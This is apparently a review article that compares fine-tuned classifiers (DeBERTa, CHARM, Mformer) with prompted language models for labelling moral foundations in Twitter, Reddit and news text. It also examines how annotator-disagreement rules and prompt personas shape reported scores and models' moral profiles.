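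The most likely explanation is that the error rates and the F1 scores come from different thresholds. One may minimise the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, a measure that the paper defines but leaves out of its tables. The other may maximise F1. If this second threshold was chosen using the test labels, DeBERTa's F1 scores are slightly too high. The prompted models gave only yes-or-no answers, so they had no threshold to adjust.

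We can estimate how much this matters by recalculating F1 for Reddit from the published error rates and the share of comments with each label. For DeBERTa trained on Twitter, loyalty falls from 0.39 to about 0.36 and sanctity from 0.39 to about 0.34. The model's average F1 becomes 0.47, the same as Sonnet 3.7's. For DeBERTa trained on Reddit, the average falls only to about 0.55, so the in-domain model still leads.

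The paper's plots also support the in-domain result. The prompted models' true-positive and false-positive rates fall mostly inside DeBERTa's curve, so DeBERTa could usually find more true examples without producing more false positives.

### Asking for all the foundations at once

A better prompt can greatly improve GPT-4o-mini's performance. Chen and colleagues found that asking about all the foundations together (all@once) significantly outperformed asking about one at a time. On Reddit, all@once reached an F1 of 0.43 for authority and 0.38 for sanctity. They suspected that the model does better because it can use the relationships between foundations.

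To test this, they borrowed the idea of a classifier chain, in which each classifier sees the text and the labels already predicted by the others. For foundation *c*, the prediction is

*ŷ*_c = *h*_c(*x*, predictions for other foundations)

where *x* is the text and *h*_c is the classifier. In their version, the researchers still ask about one foundation at a time, but add the answers that all@once gave for the other four. A prompt about authority would therefore include the text and the model's earlier answers on care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The table shows F1 on Reddit, averaged over three orderings of the foundations.

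| Foundation | One at a time | One at a time, with the other four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The extra answers bring the results close to those of all@once, as the explanation predicts. However, the human labels for different foundations are only weakly correlated. The strongest correlation, between loyalty and sanctity, is 0.24, so one label accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. That seems too little to explain why F1 for authority nearly triples.

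Including the names of the other foundations in the prompt may itself help, because the model can then judge whether a comment is about authority rather than, say, fairness. The chained prompts supplied both the names and the predictions, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Giving the model the four names with random answers would separate them.

Adding definitions or worked examples to all@once did not significantly improve AUC. Rewording the prompt or reordering the foundations changed AUC by only about 0.01. Asking the model for reasons made the results significantly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that recognising moral content may not need analytical reasoning. The scoring method could also be responsible, because once the model has written that a text doesn't mention loyalty, it will almost certainly output a 0. Its probabilities then bunch near 0 and 1 and rank the texts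 less finely.

These results are compatible with Mixtral's gain from worked examples. Examples can make a model apply a label more or less often, which changes F1 but may not affect AUC. Mixtral may also have had more room to improve with examples than GPT-4o-mini.

The choice of model mattered more than the additions to the prompt. With all@once on Reddit, GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1 70B. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one mainly on loyalty. A distilled 8B DeepSeek model scored 0.60 or less on every foundation, partly because it often wrote paragraphs instead of filling in the form.

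### Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. They then tested it on debate arguments, moral vignettes and two sets of short social rules, none of which it had been trained on. Every version used the all@once prompt.

Training on 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse at recognising moral foundations, especially loyalty and sanctity. Its loss fell to zero on the training texts but not on the validation texts, so it had probably memorised the examples. With 3,000 examples, the model got better at recognising care, fairness and authority but still got worse at recognising loyalty and sanctity.

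With 30,000 training examples, scores improved for most foundations, and the fine-tuned model beat Mformer, the RoBERTa classifier trained on the same sources, in 17 of 20 combinations of foundation and dataset. But GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning had the highest AUC in 12 of the 20. Training cost only about $39, so money isn't the main obstacle. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model how people labelled tweets, comments and news, which is of limited use for labelling a rule such as "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war".

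Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on paragraphs written by language models, where the task was to decide whether a text supports a foundation, opposes it or has nothing to do with it. Prompted GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 91% of reworded paragraphs and 60% of texts from an unfamiliar source. In both cases it was more accurate than two systems fine-tuned on the original paragraphs.

Prompting also makes it easy to add a new label. Few datasets cover liberty, so most fine-tuned classifiers can't recognise it. When the researchers added liberty to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini made one mistake on the vignettes and scored an F1 of 0.97. On one of the sets of rules, it performed about as well as encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise liberty in those rules.

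Results on the vignettes may overstate how well prompting works, though, because each vignette deals with a single foundation. The set was also published in 2015, so GPT-4o-mini may have seen it during pretraining.

The same prompt can expose ambiguous questionnaire items. GPT-4o-mini assigned every item of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to its intended foundation, but gave 4 of the 30 a second one. It assigned both fairness and authority to a statement that governments should make laws that treat everyone fairly, presumably because of the words "government" and "laws". The authority label may be a false alarm or may reflect a real flaw in the item.

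### CHARM

*Less Is Moral* introduces CHARM, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights that produces scores through a classifier instead of writing an answer. The first stage of training uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices that amount to 0.56% of the model's weights. The training data consist of 30% of the training texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news, plus MFTCXplain, a set of 3,245 tweets in four languages.

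The second stage keeps the adapted model fixed and trains the classifier on MFTCXplain alone, with three additional sources of information:

- Annotators marked the words that justified their labels, and CHARM learns to give those words more weight.
- A word list scores each text for seven kinds of cooperation, such as reciprocity and respect for property, taken from a different theory called Morality-as-Cooperation.
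- CHARM predicts whether the text is hate speech and uses that prediction to adjust its moral scores.

The first of these changes how CHARM combines the vectors for individual words. The weight *a* on each word becomes a mixture of the weight the model would otherwise give it and the weight based on the annotators' markings:

*a* = (1 − *α*) *a*_model + *α* *a*_marked

If the two weights for "traitors" are 0.10 and 0.50 and *α* is 0.5, the word gets a weight of 0.30. Training also sets *α*.

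The next table compares AUC averaged across the five foundations. Mformer and CHARM were trained on the first three kinds of text but not on the last four. GPT-4o-mini is prompted using all@once.

| Test text | Mformer | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | CHARM | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Prompted Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.89 | not reported | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Reddit | 0.84 | not reported | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
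| News | 0.72 | not reported | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Rules, Social Chemistry 101 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Rules, Moral Integrity Corpus | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Vignettes | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

CHARM clearly outperforms prompted GPT-4o-mini on in-domain text. On out-of-domain text, the two score nearly the same, except on the vignettes, where prompted GPT-4o-mini scores higher. *Less Is Moral* states in its abstract that CHARM outperforms the supervised baselines on every out-of-domain dataset, but in its results table, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scores higher than CHARM on the vignettes and ties with it on one set of rules.

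CHARM's in-domain scores may be too high. The Mformer researchers split their data separately for each foundation, so a text in the test set for sanctity may be in the training set for authority. A model that learns all the foundations together could therefore have been trained on some of its test texts. Chen and colleagues removed such texts before fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini. *Less Is Moral* keeps the same split but doesn't mention removing them when it describes the training data.

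The evidence for the cooperation scores is mixed. Without them, F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.50 on the vignettes and from 0.54 to 0.43 on the debate arguments, but AUC rises by 0.02 on both sets of rules. F1 on the vignettes is also unstable, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.67 when the researchers divided the vignettes differently in a five-fold cross-validation.

Another result raises doubts about how reliably CHARM trains. Leaving Reddit out of the training data cut its AUC on the vignettes from 0.89 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though the Twitter and news texts remained.

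*Less Is Moral* also presents CHARM as the cheaper option, because it trains in about an hour on two graphics processors and then needs no paid service. The paper gives the cost of prompting GPT-4o-mini as about $0.066 per 1,000 input tokens, but that unit must be wrong. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* lists the price as $0.15 per million tokens. At that price, $0.066 buys 440,000 tokens, roughly enough for 1,000 short texts with their prompts. Labelling 100,000 posts would cost about $7, so cost is a weak reason to avoid prompting a small model.

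### Why the studies seem to disagree

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* concludes that fine-tuning beats prompting, while Chen and colleagues conclude that the right prompt can generalise better than fine-tuning. Their results are consistent when we compare the same model on the same platforms. The table shows averages over the five foundations. The F1 scores for all@once come from *Less Is Moral*, which reran the prompt and tuned a threshold for each label on validation texts.

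| System | Twitter F1 | Twitter AUC | Reddit F1 | Reddit AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same platform | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.35 | n/a | 0.30 | n/a |
| GPT-4o-mini, all@once | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The studies used different test splits, so small differences between their scores mean little. Even so, GPT-4o-mini looks far worse than DeBERTa when given the simple prompt and asked for yes-or-no answers, but about as good as DeBERTa trained on the other platform when it uses the all@once prompt and tuned thresholds. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the prompt and how much from the thresholds. Tuning the thresholds also requires some labelled texts, so a researcher who has none couldn't get these F1 scores.

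The measure can also change which prompted model looks best. On the vignettes, GPT-4o-mini has a higher AUC than Qwen2.5-32B (0.96 against 0.88) but a lower F1 (0.69 against 0.79). The choice between them depends on whether the researcher needs to rank texts or label each one.

The studies also report opposite errors from prompted models. GPT-4 applied too many labels in the tests by Bulla and colleagues, while the Claude and GPT models in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* applied too few. The studies used different models and prompts, but they also used different labelling rules. Bulla and colleagues counted a foundation as present only if a majority of annotators chose it, while *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* required only one annotator.

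None of these four studies tests a frontier model from 2026. The newest prompted models in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* are Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, both from spring 2025, and *Less Is Moral* uses the older GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. Newer models won't necessarily do better. With the simple prompt, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.46 on Reddit and 0.53 on Twitter, nearly identical to Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic released the two only about three months apart, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform.

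## How annotator disagreement changes the comparison

The F1 and AUC scores in the previous sections depend on treating one set of labels as correct, although the annotators often disagreed. Researchers settle disagreements with a rule, such as a majority vote. A fine-tuned classifier learns that rule from its training labels, while a zero-shot prompt usually doesn't include it. This gives fine-tuning an advantage that has little to do with recognising morality, though the advantage probably explains only part of fine-tuning's lead.

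### One tweet under three rules

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, discuss a tweet about Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests. The tweet says that he needed spinal surgery after the police beat him, was unarmed and died that day. Two annotators chose harm, two cheating, two betrayal and two "nonmoral", while one chose authority and one subversion.

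These annotators may all have understood the tweet. Someone who reads it as a news report will choose nonmoral, while someone who reads it as an accusation against the police may choose harm or betrayal.

Under the any-annotator rule, one vote is enough, so the tweet expresses care, fairness, loyalty and authority. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues) instead uses a majority rule, defined as at least half the annotators. If four people labelled the tweet, harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral all pass, but if five did, no label does. An agreement-only rule would drop the tweet. Bulla and colleagues came close to this when they removed comments that some annotators called moral and others non-moral.

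A moral label passed if at least half the annotators chose it. Among tweets with an even number of annotators, about 61% of the moral labels that passed had exactly half the votes, so a strict majority rule would remove them.

Some annotators disagree because they guess differently about what a post's author believes. The coding guide by Trager and colleagues gives the example of a post that calls everything happening with abortion reprehensible. An annotator who imagines that a civil rights supporter wrote it would choose equality, and one who imagines a conservative Christian might choose purity. Other labels look like mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one worker assigned sanctity to a rule about how interesting it is to learn which shows someone watches.

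Hoover and colleagues asked annotators to be consistent but not to give up their own judgement just to agree, because that would hide real differences between readers. But the annotators were not very diverse. All 13 were undergraduates at one university, and 10 described themselves as liberal to some degree.

### Agreement by foundation

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) report annotator agreement for the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and the news texts behind the eMFD, using the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For a yes-or-no label, PABAK equals 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share of cases in which two annotators agree.

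| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Any foundation | 0.38 | 0.34 | not meaningful |

A PABAK of 0.52 means that pairs of annotators agree about authority on 76% of tweets, but they agree about whether any foundation is present on only 67%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a text is moral, rather than which foundation it expresses.

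The high PABAK values for loyalty and sanctity on Reddit are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. If two annotators each mark 2% of comments for sanctity but never mark the same one, they still agree on 96% of comments, which gives a PABAK of 0.92.

Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is much lower for rare labels. For purity in the hate speech tweets, Hoover and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.10. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, kappa ranges from 0.27 for degradation to 0.64 for loyalty. The kappas reported for the whole corpus are unusable because their column repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures in every row, probably a printing error.

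### How the rule creates missed positives

If three annotators each independently mark a foundation with probability 0.2, the any-annotator rule makes 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of texts positive, and the majority rule makes 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% positive. A model that reproduced the majority labels exactly would have perfect precision against the any-annotator labels, but it would miss about 79% of the positives and its F1 would be 0.35.

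The annotators would also score badly against these labels. Each marks 20% of the texts and so misses 59% of the positives. None of them can produce a false positive, because a text counts as positive if any annotator marks it.

The number of annotators also matters. The table keeps the probability at 0.2 and counts half the votes as a majority.

| Annotators | Positive if any annotator marks it | Positive if at least half do |
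|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 5.8% |

In the Twitter corpus, every Hurricane Sandy tweet had three annotators and most Black Lives Matter tweets had five. The any-annotator rule would therefore tend to find more moral content in the Black Lives Matter tweets even if the two collections were equally moral.

Assuming that annotators label independently exaggerates the effect, because real annotators tend to mark the same texts. The error rates in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* imply that at least one annotator marked care in about 26% of Reddit comments. Trager and colleagues report that at least half of the annotators marked it in about 13%, so a model that perfectly predicted the majority label would miss about half of the comments that at least one annotator marked. If annotators were independent and at least one still marked care in 26%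 of comments, the model would miss about 90%. For sanctity, the actual shares are about 10% and 2%, so the model would miss about 80% even with real annotators.

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* used the any-annotator rule to train DeBERTa and to score every system. It reports that prompted models assign fewer labels per text than the human data contain, and attributes this to the models' limited understanding of overlapping moral concerns. But the human data pool the labels of at least three people, and one competent reader would usually assign fewer labels than three readers combined.

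### A Bayesian model of annotators

Skorski and Landowska avoid a fixed voting rule by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They use a version of the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method for combining labels from several people. It assumes that each text *i* has a hidden true label *z*_i. Each annotator *j* has a confusion matrix, a small table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The probability that the true label is *k* is then

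Pr(*z*_i = *k*) ∝ π_k × ∏_j θ_j(*k*, *y*_ij)

Here π_k is the share of texts with label *k*, *y*_ij is the annotator's answer, and θ_j(*k*, *y*_ij) is the probability of that answer if *k* is correct.

In an invented example, 10% of texts express loyalty, and each of three annotators detects half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one annotator says yes and two say no, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 for loyalty and 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406 against it, so the text has a 24% chance of expressing loyalty. Two yes votes would raise this to 85%. If the single yes came from someone who wrongly flags 20% of texts without loyalty, the chance would be only 7%.

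The software estimates the confusion matrices by searching for the values that best explain all the answers together, starting from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Annotators who often agree with others tend to get high reliability estimates.

The dataset contains 33,686 tweets, 17,885 Reddit comments and 54,867 news segments, with about 263,000 human annotations. Skorski and Landowska gave Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick a zero-shot prompt covering all five foundations at once. They then added each model as one more annotator and repeated all the estimates.

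This last step is a weakness, because a model's answers help determine the labels it is scored against. In the example with one human yes, suppose a generative model detects 80% of loyalty texts and wrongly flags 19% of the others, close to Claude's estimated rates on Twitter. A yes from the model then raises the chance of loyalty from 24% to 56%, and a no lowers it to 7%. The influence is greatest on the news segments, which average only 1.3 human annotations each. Estimating the labels from the human answers alone would remove the problem.

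### Where the models rank among annotators

The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives an annotator marks and the share of negatives the annotator leaves unmarked. The table gives each model's percentile among the annotators, where 100 is the top.

| Foundation | Claude, Twitter | DeepSeek, Twitter | Llama, Twitter | Claude, Reddit | DeepSeek, Reddit | Llama, Reddit |
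|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 75 | 71 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fairness | 71 | 71 | 71 | 86 | 43 | 43 |
| Loyalty | 79 | 79 | 75 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Authority | 83 | 88 | 79 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Sanctity | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Any foundation | 50 | 54 | 42 | 57 | 14 | 14 |

Skorski and Landowska conclude that the models typically rank in the top quarter. That is a reasonable summary for most foundations, but not for fairness or for recognising whether a text has any moral content. The Reddit ranking involves only six people, so moving one place changes the percentile by 14 points, and a percentile of 14 presumably means last.

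On the news texts, the three models rank between the 75th and 98th percentiles on individual foundations. GPT-5 mini, tested only on news, ranks just below the middle for loyalty, authority and sanctity. But the human baseline for news is doubtful. As Mokhberian and colleagues explain, each annotator looked for one assigned foundation per article. If the analysis counts the other foundations as absent, it records annotators as missing foundations they weren't asked to look for. This might explain why the average annotator appears to miss 55% to 61% of the positives for every foundation.

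Across all three datasets, the generative models miss 19% of positives on average, compared with 53% for people, and wrongly flag 16% of negatives, compared with 10%. These error rates give the models higher balanced accuracy even when a foundation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 Reddit comments express loyalty. At the estimated error rates, Claude would find 46 of them and wrongly flag about 185 others, while the average annotator would find 24 and wrongly flag about 51. Claude has the higher balanced accuracy (86% against 71%), but the annotator has the higher F1 (0.38 against 0.33).

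Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators. The expert mostly sided with the model, but some of the published examples are less persuasive. In one, Claude assigned all five foundations to a comment about a therapist who broke a confidence, and justified sanctity on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred. Because the review covered only posts where the model found more than the annotators, it can't show how often the model misses moral content that people noticed.

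### Two papers by the same authors

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, by Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska, concludes that prompted models seriously under-detect moral content. Their later paper, *Beyond Human Judgment* (August 2025), concludes that prompted models detect it better than most annotators. Both papers test Claude Sonnet 4, so we can compare the share of positives it misses in each. The any-annotator figures come from the simple prompt.

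| Foundation | Twitter, any-annotator labels | Twitter, Bayesian labels | Reddit, any-annotator labels | Reddit, Bayesian labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 57% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% | 70% | 8% |

Differences in how annotations are turned into labels explain much of the gap. A comment that one annotator out of four marked for sanctity counts as a positive in the earlier paper, but the Bayesian model may treat that mark as a probable error.

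Claude's answers must have changed as well, most likely because the prompts differed. Its error rates in the earlier paper imply that it flagged about 16% of tweets for loyalty. In the later paper it flagged 18.7% of the tweets without loyalty and a much larger share of those with it, so at least 18.7% overall. The same calculation for loyalty on Reddit gives about 14% in the earlier paper and at least 19.5% in the later one. Scoring the original answers against the Bayesian labels would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone.

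The papers also use different baselines. The earlier one compares the models with DeBERTa, while *Beyond Human Judgment* compares them with individual people and tests no fine-tuned classifier. A prompted model could beat most annotators and still lose to a classifier trained on thousands of their pooled labels. The later paper's results are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that DeBERTa reproduces any-annotator labels better, though they undermine the claim that high miss rates reveal a basic failure to understand morality.

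### What fine-tuned and prompted models learn

When researchers fine-tune DeBERTa on any-annotator labels, its training data include many texts that only one person considered moral. The classifier learns to estimate whether at least one annotator would mark a text, which is what the test measures. Training on majority labels would teach it to label fewer texts as moral.

This advantage can persist across platforms. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* applied the any-annotator rule to both Twitter and Reddit, so a classifier trained on one had already learned the labelling rule used on the other. The classifier's out-of-domain scores may therefore overstate how well it would match an archive labelled by majority vote.

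Fine-tuning can also outperform prompting without the any-annotator rule. Trager and colleagues used majority labels and found that fine-tuned BERT substantially outperformed prompted Llama-3 and Ministral models with 8 billion weights. But BERT had again learned the labeling rule used in the test, and the prompted models were small, so this result doesn't isolate the rule's effect either.

Removing disputed texts might seem to give a fine-tuned model cleaner lessons. Mokhberian and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy:

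*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each label's share of the votes. The entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same single label. The Freddie Gray tweet scores 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels.

Mokhberian and colleagues found that removing the texts with the highest entropy improved a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on Twitter, helped only slightly on Reddit and did not help on news. But they filtered the data before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test became easier too. Their baseline, removing the same number of texts at random, controls for the amount of data but not for the difficulty of the test. The gain therefore doesn't show that the classifier would do better on an unfiltered archive.

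A prompted model applies a standard that depends on its pretraining and the prompt. If a researcher switches from any-annotator to majority labels, the model's answers stay the same, but some answers counted as misses become correct and some counted as correct become false alarms. The researcher can convey part of the labelling rule through worked examples, use a few hundred labelled texts to set a threshold, or describe the rule in the prompt, for instance by asking whether at least one of three readers would see loyalty in the text.

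The effect of the labeling rule would be easy to measure because both social media corpora keep each annotator's labels. A researcher could fine-tune the same encoder once on any-annotator labels and once on majority labels, then score both versions and a prompted model against both sets. If the fine-tuned encoder keeps most of its lead over the prompted model when the training and test rules differ, that lead comes more from learning the foundations than from learning the rule.

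## Measuring and shifting a model's moral profile by prompting

Researchers also measure moral value alignment by prompting generative models for their own moral judgements, rather than for labels on someone else's text. A one-line persona in the prompt can shift those judgements substantially. The scores are hard to interpret because a model's questionnaire answers do not reliably predict how it judges specific cases.

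### From answers to a profile

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-30 to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. For the relevance half of the questionnaire, their procedure has five steps:

1. State the task and list the six allowed labels, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant".
2. Add an example to show the format, such as "The sky is blue" with the label "very relevant".
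3. Give one item, such as whether someone showed a lack of loyalty, and let the model supply the label.
4. Convert the label to a number from 0 to 5.
5. Repeat the item with different example labels and keep the most common answer.

They restart the prompt for every item, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. The score for foundation *f* is the average of its six answers:

*s*_f = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₆) / 6

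If the loyalty items get 3, 2, 3, 4, 1 and 2, the loyalty score is their average, 15/6 = 2.5. Researchers average answers to the newer MFQ-2 the same way. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages each persona's answers into six scores between 1 and 5.

Abdulhai and colleagues compare a model with a human group by adding up the absolute differences between the model's five scores and the group's averages.

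All 30 items count in the same direction, so a model that strongly agrees with everything gets the maximum score on all five foundations. The two extra questions can expose this. One is whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong, and a model that calls it extremely relevant is probably not responding to the content.

### Why GPT-3 looked conservative

Abdulhai and colleagues used three human samples: 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. They split each into liberals, moderates and conservatives, which gives nine groups.

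Without a persona in the prompt, most of the models came closest to a conservative group. DaVinci2, one of the largest versions of GPT-3, was 1.23 away from the conservative internet users, or about 0.25 per foundation. PaLM was 0.90 away from the Korean conservatives. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have a slight conservative bias.

The evidence for this is weak. PaLM was almost as close to the Korean moderates (0.93) as to the conservatives. A model can also look conservative by failing to distinguish between the foundations, because conservatives tend to weight all five about equally. Suppose liberals average 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and conservatives average 3 on everything. A program that answers 3 to every item would differ from the liberals by a total of 6 points and match the conservatives perfectly. DaVinci2's default profile was fairly flat. The problem remains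 in newer work, where three of the six models Andersen and Dichas tested gave flat or middling answers that looked nearly human on average.

Abdulhai and colleagues also report that DaVinci3, which they believe OpenAI trained with human feedback, was further from people than DaVinci2. Its distance to the nearest group was larger (1.82 against 1.23), but its average distance across all nine groups was slightly smaller (2.81 against 2.90), so the data don't show that this training made the model less human-like overall.

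### Political personas

A one-sentence persona such as "You are politically liberal" is enough to change DaVinci2's moral profile. The table shows the profile's distance from each human group, without a persona and with the persona that matches the group.

| Human sample | Liberals: none → liberal persona | Moderates: none → moderate persona | Conservatives: none → conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
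| Internet users | 4.03 → 2.53 | 1.48 → 1.48 | 1.23 → 2.44 |
| American students | 4.83 → 2.60 | 2.98 → 1.88 | 2.57 → 2.90 |
| Korean students | 3.53 → 1.63 | 2.88 → 1.58 | 2.57 → 2.97 |

In every sample, the liberal persona brings DaVinci2 much closer to liberals, but the conservative persona moves it further from conservatives. With the conservative persona, the model gives too little weight to fairness, which human conservatives still rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a caricature of conservatism. The other models they tested didn't adapt to political personas in the same way.

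*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2023) examined the arguments models write rather than their questionnaire answers. Each prompt described a situation, named a liberal or conservative identity and specified whether the action was moral or immoral. The model wrote a justification of about 50 words. With 3,000 situations, two identities and two verdicts, each model received 12,000 prompts.

Simmons scored the justifications with three word lists: the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD. The score for a foundation is its share of all the moral content found:

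share of *f* = (score for *f*) / (total score for all five foundations)

The persona's effect on a foundation is that foundation's share of the moral words in the liberal version minus its share in the conservative version. If the liberal version contains three care words and one authority word, and the conservative version contains two of each, the effect on care is 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points.

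Four models, five foundations and three word lists give 60 average effects. In 49 of them, the persona moved the text in the direction found in research on American voters, with more care and fairness for liberals and more loyalty, authority and sanctity for conservatives. The other 11 effects were all smaller than one percentage point. The pattern is consistent, but the 60 results aren't independent because all three lists scored the same texts. The prompt supplied the verdict, so the results cover only how the models justify it.

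Simmons also examined whether larger models imitate political groups more strongly. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.69 for five models from Meta's OPT family and 0.23 for four GPT-3 models. The GPT-3 figure rose to 0.84 when he added two GPT-3.5 models. But these have 175 billion weights, the same as the largest GPT-3 model he tested, so their stronger imitation must have a cause other than size, probably their additional training.

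### Newer models and an American baseline

In 2025, Kirgis tested 21 models from six providers on 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour in each vignette was, from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared these ratings with those of the American sample that had originally rated the vignettes. He sent each vignette separately, so their order couldn't affect the ratings.

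For most models, he averaged ten answers per vignette. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he instead used the probabilities of the three likeliest ratings:

score = *r*₁*p*₁ + *r*₂*p*₂ + *r*₃*p*₃

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.20 to a rating of 2, 0.70 to a 3 and 0.08 to a 4, its score is 0.40 + 2.10 + 0.32 = 2.82. The score reflects uncertainty that a single answer would not show. Because these probabilities add up to only 0.98, the score is slightly too low, and dividing it by 0.98 would give 2.88. The formula could therefore make the OpenAI and xAI models look more lenient than the others, though probably not by much.

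On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the American sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated especially leniently. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers encourage. One loyalty vignette describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year, which a model trained to be candid might rate as less serious.

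Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite of this liberal slant, but they tested much older models with a different instrument. Their result may also partly reflect flat answers.

Kirgis also concludes that models move further from the human baseline as they become larger and more capable. He bases this on a plot that uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's ratings to two numbers. The more capable and recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lie far from the human point, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lie closer. The trend is plausible, but two dimensions may not preserve the distances between the full sets of ratings, and the study includes only two models each from xAI and DeepSeek. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so capability may not be the cause. A more direct test of the trend's strength would calculate every model's distance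 from the human ratings and compare it with an independent measure of capability.

The newest models he used, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025. Not all studies published in 2026 use newer ones. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Claude and Mistral in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026). They also found low ratings for loyalty violations, which averaged 1.50 out of 4, compared with 2.86 for fairness violations.

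Aksoy found in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* that a model's profile can also change with the language of the questionnaire. Translation changes the wording too, so some of the difference may not be cultural.

### Sensitivity to wording and order

A useful profile should stay stable when the prompt changes slightly. Abdulhai and colleagues report that DaVinci2's answers to the first ten questions had an average standard deviation of 0.69 on the 0–5 scale. DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time to five of these questions, but for three others the standard deviation was above 1.

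They ran the models at temperature 0, so each model gave its most likely answer every time. If the figures come from the standard prompt, most of this variation must come from the example label, which was the only thing that changed. The moral answers would then have depended partly on whether the example called the sky "very relevant" or "not very relevant". Because only the label changed, the main experiment used at most six different prompts per question, although it asked each question 50 times.

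In another test, Abdulhai and colleagues put one of 50 unrelated book dialogues before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores barely changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less overall. These results suggest that a profile is reasonably stable across unrelated contexts, at least for some foundations.

The order of the rating scale could also bias the scores. Abdulhai et al. and Kirgis both publish prompts that list the options from lowest to highest. If a model tends to choose options near the end of a list, it will appear to have stronger moral concerns than it does. This bias would raise the scores for all the foundations by similar amounts, so it should distort comparisons with people more than comparisons between the model's own foundations. Researchers could detect it by reversing the list. A model that chose "very relevant"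 because of the content should choose it again, even though the label has moved from fifth to second.

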